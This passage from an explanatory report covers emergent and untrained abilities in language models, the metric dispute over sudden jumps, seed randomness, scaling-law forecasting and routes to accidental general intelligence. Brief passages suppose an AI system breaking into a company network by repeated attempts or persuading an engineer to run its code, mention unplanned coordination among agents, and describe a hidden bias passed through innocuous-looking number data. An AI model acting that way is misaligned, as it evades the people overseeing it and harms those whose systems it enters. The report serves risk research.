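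Only untrained abilities are accidental by definition. An ability that developers are working hard to produce may improve sharply, but this is an accident only if it surprises them. Developers may also want a world model and choose data to encourage one. An untrained ability can improve too gradually for anyone to call its arrival sudden.

The best-known example of an emergent world model is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The training data did not show the board, but the researchers found a representation of it inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as a possible case of emergence, but note that a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" rather than a compact model. They also see only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose moves. How surprising the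 result is also remains unclear, because a network can hardly predict legal moves without information about where the pieces are.

Scientists outside AI use the word "emergent" differently again. In *Emergence* (2025), a review covering physics, biology and the social sciences, McKenzie calls a property emergent if a system has it and its individual parts do not. Wetness is an example, because a single water molecule isn't wet. He adds that nobody has established whether suddenness or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence in this sense. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that the abilities of language models qualify, because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can work them out from its units. But by this definition, nearly everything a neural network does is emergent, including what its developers trained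 it to do, since no single unit can perform a task like translating a sentence.

Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter standard for emergence, which requires a system to form and use a simpler internal description of its subject. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature instead of tracking every molecule. By this standard, a model that suddenly learns to add might show no emergence at all. The new ability could still surprise the model's developers, so knowing whether it counts as emergent does little to help someone judge the risk of an accident.

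### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The smaller models' scores were flat, so extending the trend would not have predicted the improvement.

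In one test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suspected that the design was the problem and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that change. A larger model of much the same design was enough, without the component that GPT-3's developers thought was missing.

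Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent. If a single error spoils the result, the chance of success is

p × p × … × p = pᴸ.

A steady improvement in p then produces a much steeper improvement in the score:

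| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Between the first and third rows, accuracy at each step rises by less than a quarter, but success at the ten-step task rises more than eightfold. The model seems unable to do the 100-step task until its accuracy at each step is close to perfect.

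Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-3 and related models add two four-digit numbers. As the models got larger, the share of fully correct answers jumped, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. The researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that produced many claims of emergence. Over 92 percent of those claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores, which give credit only for an exact match or only when the model's top choice is correct.

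A test with too few questions can also hide an ability. If a small model gets one sum in a thousand right, it has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of a hundred sums. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the models more sums, even the small ones did better than chance.

Gaps between model sizes cause a similar problem. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. The last gain is by far the biggest, but the last model is also 13 times larger than the one before it. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the chance of getting each digit right rises from 22 to 43 to 93 percent, a much more gradual rise. Without models of intermediate sizes, nobody can tell how sharp the change was.

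A smoother score can also mislead. An answer of 19,345 instead of 12,345 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) argues that changing the measure does not make emergent abilities disappear. It cites jumps that remain on several tasks, including French–English translation and questions about the periodic table.

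Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found stronger evidence that some thresholds are real. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then compared the models' test scores with their loss, which is the average error in predicting the next fragment of text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next fragment a probability of about 11 percent (e^−2.2).

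Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions by the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can rise smoothly, but the threshold remained. Another smooth measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, but it can improve without the model learning anything about the answers. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that confidently picks one at random averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 percent gets 0.75, which is better only because the model isn't overconfident.

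Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. A fairly small model can therefore cross the threshold if it trains for long enough, and an analyst who watches only for larger models would miss it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in AI ability but not others. Researchers have seen sharp changes even in smooth measures, as well as in the error on individual examples and inside networks during training.

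Even when an AI system's underlying skills improve smoothly, the resulting jump in what it can do can be dangerous. Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes ten steps, and the company cares only whether an AI system gets in. A system with 80 percent accuracy at each step succeeds in 11 percent of attempts, but if failures have no consequences for it, twenty independent attempts give it a 90 percent chance of getting in at least once. The company could have used the smooth improvement as a warning only if someone had identified the ten steps, measured them in earlier models and known how much reliability was enough. People won't have done this for an ability they haven't thought of.

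The calculation also shows how a missing component of general intelligence could seem to appear suddenly. If planning a long project requires a hundred correct decisions, a model can improve for years without completing one. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so errors at different steps are not independent. A model that learned to check its work could therefore improve much faster than the table implies.

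### Learning where to look

Some abilities do arrive abruptly within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates why by looking inside Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. The study covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. Each of the ten runs used a different seed, the number that determines a model's random starting weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart.

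In one copying test, the model saw a string of numbers once, then again without the last number, which it had to supply. Baherwani and colleagues counted the ability as present once the right number was the model's most likely next word. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all twenty models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Even models of the same size acquired it at different points in training, though the larger ones acquired it earlier on average.

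The timing also depended on the task. Even small models learned early to complete a word already used in the text, such as "attention" after "atten-". Larger models learned to continue a numbered list sooner than smaller ones. Models of about 124 million parameters often still could not do the task that Kevin Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2, which was to work out that John gave the drink to Mary.

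In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues traced, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability can rise gradually, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. But a model trains on about 2 billion fragments of text between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks.

To find the cause, the researchers compared the last checkpoint before the jump with the first one after it. Each attention head has an attention pattern, a table of weights that determines how much each word draws on each earlier word. Before the jump, two heads important to the copying task spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous number and the other to the place in the first string that the model had to copy from.

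Baherwani and colleagues then gave both checkpoints the same text and copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, one head at a time. This changed only which parts of the text the head attended to, not the earlier model's weights. For each head, they recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. No single head was enough, but copying the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could do the task.

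The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed to do the task and was mainly attending to the wrong parts of the text. But the experiment gave it a lot of help, because the copied pattern came from a model that had already solved the same example. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head shifted its attention from "John" to "Mary", so copying its pattern also supplied much of the answer. The patching also brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps, so it does not show that a model from early in training could almost do the task.

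When the researchers repeated the copying task with different strings, the sets of important heads overlapped nearly five times as much as chance would predict, which suggests that the heads were not specific to one string. The jumps still came at different times for different strings, so even a simple ability like copying did not arrive all at once.

An artificial task shows why partial progress may not reduce a model's error. The model receives 16 random bits (zeros and ones) and has to produce 16 new ones. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and the model has to learn which three. If it uses only two of them, it still has a 50 percent chance of being wrong, the same as if it used none. Its error falls only when it uses all three, so long periods without progress end in sudden drops.

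There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. Consistent with this, Baherwani and colleagues found that the task was hardest when each answer depended on about half of the bits. With 32 bits, the models almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on just one bit or on all of them. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the right bits in the 16-bit task, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately.

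More heads also helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. This may explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier. MLP-Mixer, a different design, learned the bit task about ten times as fast as the standard design but did worse on another artificial task, so changing the design can make one ability appear sooner and another later.

Changing the training data can also have unplanned effects. Baherwani and colleagues trained some models on strings of nested brackets or patterns from a simple grid simulation before any English. These models tended to start repeating earlier words sooner, and one that had begun with the grid patterns learned the Mary-and-John task when its counterparts did not. The effect may be partly luck, because there were only four seeds and results varied a lot between runs. If it is real, developers could make a language ability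 appear earlier by training on data that contains no language.

### Abilities that depend on luck

Developers usually train only one model of each size, which makes it hard to notice the role of chance in what a model learns. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits. Among models of the same size, some handled the longer sums and others failed badly, with relatively few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

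A gradual change in the odds can look like a threshold. Suppose models of four increasing sizes have 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent chances of learning a skill, and a company trains one of each. The company has a 34 percent chance of seeing the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9). It would naturally conclude that the skill requires a model of the third size, although 30 percent of models of the second size would learn it.

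Zhao and colleagues also found a real minimum size in their experiments. Models with one layer never learned to handle the longer sums, and successful models first appeared at three layers in their main comparison. This minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded. Models still split into successes and failures when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a smooth measure of error.

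Qwen2.5, a family of ordinary language models, showed a similar split. Training many of these models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers gave random new weights to the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on news text mixed with exam questions. With exam questions making up 10 percent of the data, the 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The other scored at least 25 percent, which is what guessing would produce. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25 percent or better. Much of the difference therefore came from learning how to answer rather than from knowing the subject.

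The seed can also determine which rule a model learns. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" All the training examples of this task fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order. On new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most of the larger models always followed the grammatical rule, but some always followed the simpler one. Developers could not have used results on the training examples to tell which rule a model had learned.

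Other research has found more consistency. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Oskar van der Wal and colleagues in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training across random seeds, although some runs differed substantially. The experiments that showed the most randomness also used small models and simple tasks. Baherwani and colleagues studied only models with up to a billion parameters and leave open whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. In their copying task, the larger models succeeded with every seed.

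Greater size might therefore make the results of leading models more consistent between training runs. But on tasks at the limit of a leading model's abilities, results may still vary, as they do when small Pythia models try to copy a string. Testing this would require training the same leading model several times, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars per run.

### What was trained and what was not

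Researchers need to know what the training contained and rewarded to establish that an ability was untrained. Krakauer and colleagues point out that claims of untrained abilities assume that the model has not memorised similar examples, that simpler models lack the ability, and that the ability was unexpected given the training data. They do not think anyone has conclusively verified these assumptions.

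The classic case is in-context learning in GPT-3. OpenAI trained the model to predict the next word of ordinary text, but the researchers who introduced it showed that it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Wei and colleagues note that pre-training didn't explicitly include these tasks, and that people probably don't know all the tasks such models can learn this way.

Tom Brown and GPT-3's other developers checked whether the answers to their arithmetic test were in the model's training text. They searched for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating. But the text certainly contained other sums, so GPT-3 had been trained on arithmetic, even if not on most of these problems.

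Training also rewarded the ability to learn from examples, although nobody had chosen it as a goal. Ordinary text is full of repeated names, lists and tables, and a model predicts these better if it uses patterns from earlier in the text. Olsson and colleagues found that models' advantage in predicting words late in a text, compared with early ones, grew sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion fragments of text into training, just as induction heads formed.

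That could have been a coincidence, so they changed the design to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models, which normally never develop in-context learning, then developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. Barez and colleagues consider this better evidence of the ability's cause than removing heads from a finished model, which shows only that the model depends on them once trained.

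A single untrained ability may make many others possible. Krakauer and colleagues cite an argument by Sheng Lu and colleagues that most supposedly emergent abilities result from better in-context learning and from training models to follow instructions. If that is right, an analyst who counted translation, arithmetic and word puzzles as separate missing abilities could see several appear at once.

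Users can also discover an ability long after training has ended. In 2022 Wei and colleagues found that some large models solved more mathematical word problems when the examples in their input included the intermediate steps. They report that this worked better than ordinary examples only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Someone who had tried it only on a smaller model would have had good reason to dismiss it, and would then have underestimated what larger models could do.

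Developers later trained models to reason in steps. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, an experimental version of its R1 model. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers, mainly in mathematics and programming, and for setting out its reasoning in a required format, but gave it no worked examples of good reasoning at this stage. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it checked or reconsidered its work more often, although DeepSeek had not specifically rewarded this.

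Zichen Liu and colleagues soon replied that DeepSeek's starting model already wrote such second thoughts before reinforcement learning. Yang Yue and colleagues found that the trained versions of other models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original versions solved as many problems or more when given enough attempts. A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made an existing ability reliable instead of creating a new one. Researchers at Nvidia later trained a small model for longer and reported that it solved some kinds of problem that the original never solved, so this explanation may not cover every case.

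A rare ability that becomes reliable can matter as much for accident risk as a new one. A model that completes a dangerous task once in fifty attempts may look harmless in a short test, and later training for another purpose could make it succeed most of the time. The DeepSeek case also shows how hard it is to call an ability untrained. Nobody taught the model to reconsider its answers, but its training data included a great deal of text by people who reconsidered theirs, and the reward favoured whatever led to correct answers.

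Untrained behaviour can also involve several systems at once. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described unplanned coordination among OpenAI agents.

The most direct way to find out whether an ability depends on particular training data is to remove the data and train again. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models did not acquire the hazardous knowledge, and further training could not easily bring it out. Models of that size apparently do not develop such specialised knowledge without relevant training data, but the experiment is weaker evidence about general skills, such as planning, that a model could learn from almost any text.

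Reading the training data is not a reliable substitute for such experiments. Barez and colleagues also describe work by Alex Cloud and colleagues in which one model produced sequences of numbers and a second model was trained on them. The second model picked up a hidden bias of the first, although the numbers seemed unrelated to it. The bias was a preference and not a skill, but the second model's developers could have read every line of the data without seeing what they were training.

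## How well new abilities can be predicted

Developers cannot read a model's training data and tell what the model will learn, so they extrapolate from smaller models. They can often forecast how well a larger model will predict the next word, but forecasting its other abilities is much harder.

### Predicting the loss

A model's loss, its average error in predicting the next fragment of text, falls in a regular way as training compute grows. A common formula is

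L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c,

where C is the compute and a, b and c are numbers that researchers fit to smaller training runs. The first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the error that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 2.50, 2.29 and 2.13. The formula fits them with a = 1, b = 0.1 and c = 1.5. It gives a loss of 1.75 for a run with a million units, ten thousand times as many as the largest of the three.

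OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss over this range. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that researchers fitted the formula to models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the main run began, and it closely matched the actual loss. Outsiders cannot check how they did it because OpenAI did not publish the models' sizes or the training method.

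Researchers with smaller budgets have had less success. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attributed much of this to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how much each step changes the weights. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings for each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

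Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones. About 8 percent of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73 percent chance for the large one, and could easily mistake the effect of bad settings for an effect of size.

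Even after thorough tuning, the law held for only about a tenfold increase in model size. Beyond that, the prediction depends more and more on c, which is hard to estimate from small runs. In the example above, a curve with c = 1.2 passes within 0.01 of the same three points but gives a loss of 1.68 instead of 1.75 for the largest run.

### From loss to test scores

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also registered predictions of its score on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It based them on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

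The method extrapolates the average of −log(pass rate), where the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. If this quantity halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, a pass rate of 1 percent becomes 10 percent, then 32 percent, then 56 percent. A researcher who knows the first two rates can predict the others. But if a small model succeeds only once in a million attempts, she will probably measure a rate of zero and have nothing to extrapolate. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once, so it predicted how much an existing ability would improve but not when a new one would appear.

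Some trends also reverse. In one test, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of its outcome. Among OpenAI's earlier models, larger ones had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better.

Irregular results like this are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. As the loss fell, scores on 18 of the tasks (39 percent) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. Scores on the other 28 got worse, changed direction, fluctuated too much to predict, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

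Small changes in method can turn a predictable task into an unpredictable one. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the scores of Gadre and colleagues' models changed direction, while those in another study improved steadily. The studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Lourie and colleagues also found that measuring loss on computer code instead of web text could change which of two training datasets looked better. They accept that better techniques may make more tasks predictable. Gadre and colleagues reported that averages over dozens of tests follow clearer trends than single tests do. Such averages may be enough for investors, but they are little help in predicting a particular dangerous ability.

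Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that one reason for the difficulty is the way multiple-choice tests are scored. They gave twelve such tests to models from five families and calculated, for each question, how closely the score followed training compute. On a set of science questions, the probability that a model gave to the right answer, among everything it could have written, had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to 40 percent when they compared the right answer only with the other listed options, and fell further when they marked each answer simply as right or wrong.

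Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4. It chooses correctly if the three wrong answers get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets 0.5. A researcher who wants to predict the score must also predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change. These changes do not cancel out over many questions, and using the Brier score, a smoother measure, did not solve the problem. The finding covers only multiple-choice tests, so it does not explain failures on open-ended tasks.

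A more modest goal is to predict the best score anyone is likely to reach with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this upper boundary on six tests, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For 10²⁴ calculations of pre-training, the estimated boundary is 83 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and 54 percent on the hardest problems in a mathematics collection. The estimates account for post-training, which most scaling laws leave out. But they assume that developers keep using similar methods, so a new kind of post-training could move the boundary.

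### Loss thresholds

A developer who knows the loss threshold for an ability, such as the 2.2 that Du and colleagues found for four tests, can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute a model needs to reach it. In the example with three small runs, the loss reaches 2.2 at about 35 units of compute, so she could predict that a model trained with less would not have the ability.

However, researchers can find the threshold only by training a model past it, so the method gives no warning before an ability first appears. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion fragments of text, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four tests. A researcher with only these models would have had no sign that an improvement was coming.

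A threshold also applies only to a particular ability and kind of training. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models learned to recall sequences of numbers from earlier in their input. They became able to resume an interrupted sequence at one loss and to continue it at another. Each loss was nearly the same for models of different sizes, although the smallest model was an exception in one comparison. Du and colleagues kept the training text, how it was divided into fragments and the network's design fixed. Developers often change their training data from one model to the next, and Lourie and colleagues warn that this breaks the link between loss and ability.

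### Fine-tuning a smaller model

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to predict a threshold before any model reaches it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further on examples of a particular task. A model that fails at the task may then succeed, and with more examples, weaker models can succeed too.

The researchers take saved copies of a small model from different points in its training and fine-tune each one on different numbers of examples. They describe the test score as

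score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

The score stays at B, the level of guessing, until the loss L falls below the threshold E, and then rises at a rate of A. With D examples, the threshold is

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C come from fitting the formula to the fine-tuned models' scores. Suppose the threshold is 2.15 with 3,000 examples, 2.05 with 400 and 1.95 with 55. Each cut to about a seventh lowers it by 0.1. For an ordinary model that only sees five examples in its input, the threshold should then be about 1.83.

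Snell and colleagues tested this on models with 3 billion parameters, none of which could do the tasks to any useful degree, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss. The researchers then left out the more advanced copies to see how early they could have predicted successfully. The last column of the table converts this lead into time, assuming the compute behind leading models grows fourfold each year.

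| Test | How far ahead, in compute | Advance warning |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| Everyday questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

A year's warning of a dangerous ability would be valuable, but this method was tried on familiar tests, and the larger models already existed. It was also not perfectly reliable, since one prediction on the word problems failed although an earlier one had succeeded.

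Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in a difficult test called APPS. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size. A small error in loss can also change such a forecast a lot. The predicted threshold was only 0.15 below the largest model's loss, yet reaching it would take more than four times as many parameters.

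The fine-tuning method needs training examples, which are easy to collect for exam questions but harder to collect for an ability such as running a long project. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning will work less well when a task combines many skills. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change the model would have undergone later or brings out an ability the model already has.

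### Comparing model families

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests, without training any models themselves. They found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in scores. Families differed in how much compute they needed to reach a given level on these factors. The researchers could use a model's position on the factors to predict its score on some other task.

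The prediction follows an S-shaped curve,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−P)),

where P is a weighted sum of the factors plus a constant. When P is −4, the score is 2 percent. It is 5 percent at −3, 50 percent at 0 and 95 percent at 3. A small rise from 2 to 5 percent among weak models can therefore give away a large jump to come. If every weak model has a P of −10 or less, though, all of them will score practically zero and the researcher cannot tell where the curve begins to rise.

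Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They correctly predicted large improvements on tasks that other researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models. The formulas remained accurate even for Llama 3.1 405B, which used several hundred times as much compute as any model in the original fit.

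OpenAI's HumanEval predictions covered a longer range, but only for models that it had trained in similar ways. The formulas from Ruan and colleagues work across families, but they require a model's scores on the standard tests, so they can be used only after the model exists. For example, Ruan and colleagues predicted Llama 3.1's skill at unscrambling words from its own scores on those tests. An earlier prediction would require first predicting the standard scores from compute, which is reliable only within a family of models with similar training.

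The researchers also used results from weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Programming skill was especially important. The result is encouraging because agent tasks combine several abilities, but each agent test had only one or two stronger models on which to check the predictions.

### Signals inside the network

Researchers might also predict an ability by detecting the parts of a network that produce it while those parts are still forming. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) argues that developers could use such signs to prevent unsafe abilities from appearing.

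The best example is still the sudden improvement in in-context learning that Catherine Olsson and colleagues observed as induction heads formed. They studied 34 models, and in every one with more than one layer, the gap between the loss early and late in a text grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Before the change, the model typically gave the right word at most 16 percent more probability late in a text than early on, compared with about 49 percent more afterwards.

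The change depends on two kinds of attention head. The heads that form first look at the previous word, and induction heads then build on them. A developer who sees the first kind could therefore expect the second. But the whole transition takes less than 1 percent of a training run of 300 billion fragments of text. Researchers learned what to look for by studying models that already had the ability, so these signs could not have warned them the first time it appeared.

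Baherwani and colleagues had the same problem, since they had to copy attention patterns from a later version of the model. Internal signals have therefore helped researchers explain new abilities much more than predict them.

### Forecasts by people

People can also forecast events for which there is no curve to fit, such as the arrival of AGI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

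One surprise does not prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 cases. But the institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Other forecasts were far too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals were still training and hiring large numbers of radiologists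 in 2025.

Forecasters can err in opposite directions on similar problems. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat the top human players. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

The recent underestimates were mostly about test scores, while Simon's and Hinton's overestimates were about whole jobs. A program can become very good at one part of a job, such as reading images in radiology, without being able to do the rest. AGI is more like a job than a single test, so recent underestimates of progress on tests don't show that forecasters' dates for AGI are too late.

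Those dates differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In July 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus showed October 2032 for its "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one, about 22 years before the median expert's date.

The gap is partly due to different definitions of AGI. The institute asked about systems that outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Metaculus uses lists of specific tests. The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its panel gave a median chance of 80 percent. Without that assumption, the dates would be even later. Nobody can say which panel was better calibrated until one of these systems exists.

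### Abilities without a test

Every successful prediction described above began with someone choosing an ability and a way to measure it. OpenAI used a set of programming problems, Snell and colleagues used training examples, and Ruan and colleagues used scores from weaker models. Someone also had to ask the forecasters in the tournament about the Mathematical Olympiad. If nobody has thought of an ability, nobody can extrapolate scores for it or ask forecasters about it.

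Recent work has not removed this limitation. Zhang and colleagues estimate boundaries only for existing tests, and no published method is known to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

The closest thing to an exception comes from earlier research, cited by Lourie and colleagues, which found that models with the same loss and training data have the same abilities, whatever their size or design. If this were true of every ability, a new model with the same data and no lower loss than its predecessor could not gain a surprising ability from pre-training, and a developer could rule out such surprises without having to name them. But researchers have been able to check the finding only on abilities they had tests for, and some abilities vary with the random seed even in otherwise identical training runs. The finding also does not cover abilities that appear when the loss falls further,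 or that come from post-training or a new harness.

Internal signals might also help, because a researcher can notice a sudden change in a network without knowing which ability it affects. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the training loss showed a visible bump when induction heads formed, but the bump alone didn't identify what the models had learned. In a large model that is learning thousands of things at different times, such bumps may also average out into a smooth curve.

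The joint effect of several abilities is just as hard to predict. A developer might correctly forecast a model's scores for programming and persuasion without asking whether the model could persuade an engineer to run a program it had written. Ten abilities can form 1,013 different combinations of two or more, and few of those combinations have a test.

Ruan and colleagues' predictions about agents show that some effects of combining abilities can be predicted, but the researchers needed results from weaker agents to work out how much each ability mattered. This can't be done for an ability that no existing system has. If no system has lasting memory, for example, there are no data on how much it would help a system that can already plan. An analyst could then accurately predict when systems will gain lasting memory and still not know whether the resulting system would be generally intelligent.

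Developers can reduce the number of unnamed abilities by searching for them. In 2025 Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune had one language model invent tasks for another and record where the other unexpectedly succeeded or failed. Such a search finds an ability only after a model has acquired it, so it gives no warning of the ability's first appearance. Researchers can then build a test for the ability and try to predict how it will develop in the next model.

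## Estimating the risk from an uncertain list of components

Anyone estimating the risk of accidental emergence has to work from an unreliable list of components. The list may include some that general intelligence does not require and omit others that it does, and there are only rough forecasts of when AI systems will acquire the components they lack. The estimate also depends on which events are counted, because a system could acquire a missing component in at least three ways.

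### Three routes to an accident

In the simplest case, a single model gains its last missing component during training. A company might train a model to fix software bugs, and the model might also learn to keep a long project on course. The developers control the training run and can test the model before anyone else uses it, so they have a fair chance of noticing the new ability.

A harness can also supply the missing component, much as a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. Someone outside the company can add one months after the model's release, when the developers have finished their tests. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes harnesses that range from simple prompting strategies to elaborate programs that let a model search documents, run code and direct other agents. According to the paper, people usually build a harness for one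 subject, which can make the system worse at others. The harnesses to watch are therefore those that help with almost any task, for example by adding memory that lasts from week to week.

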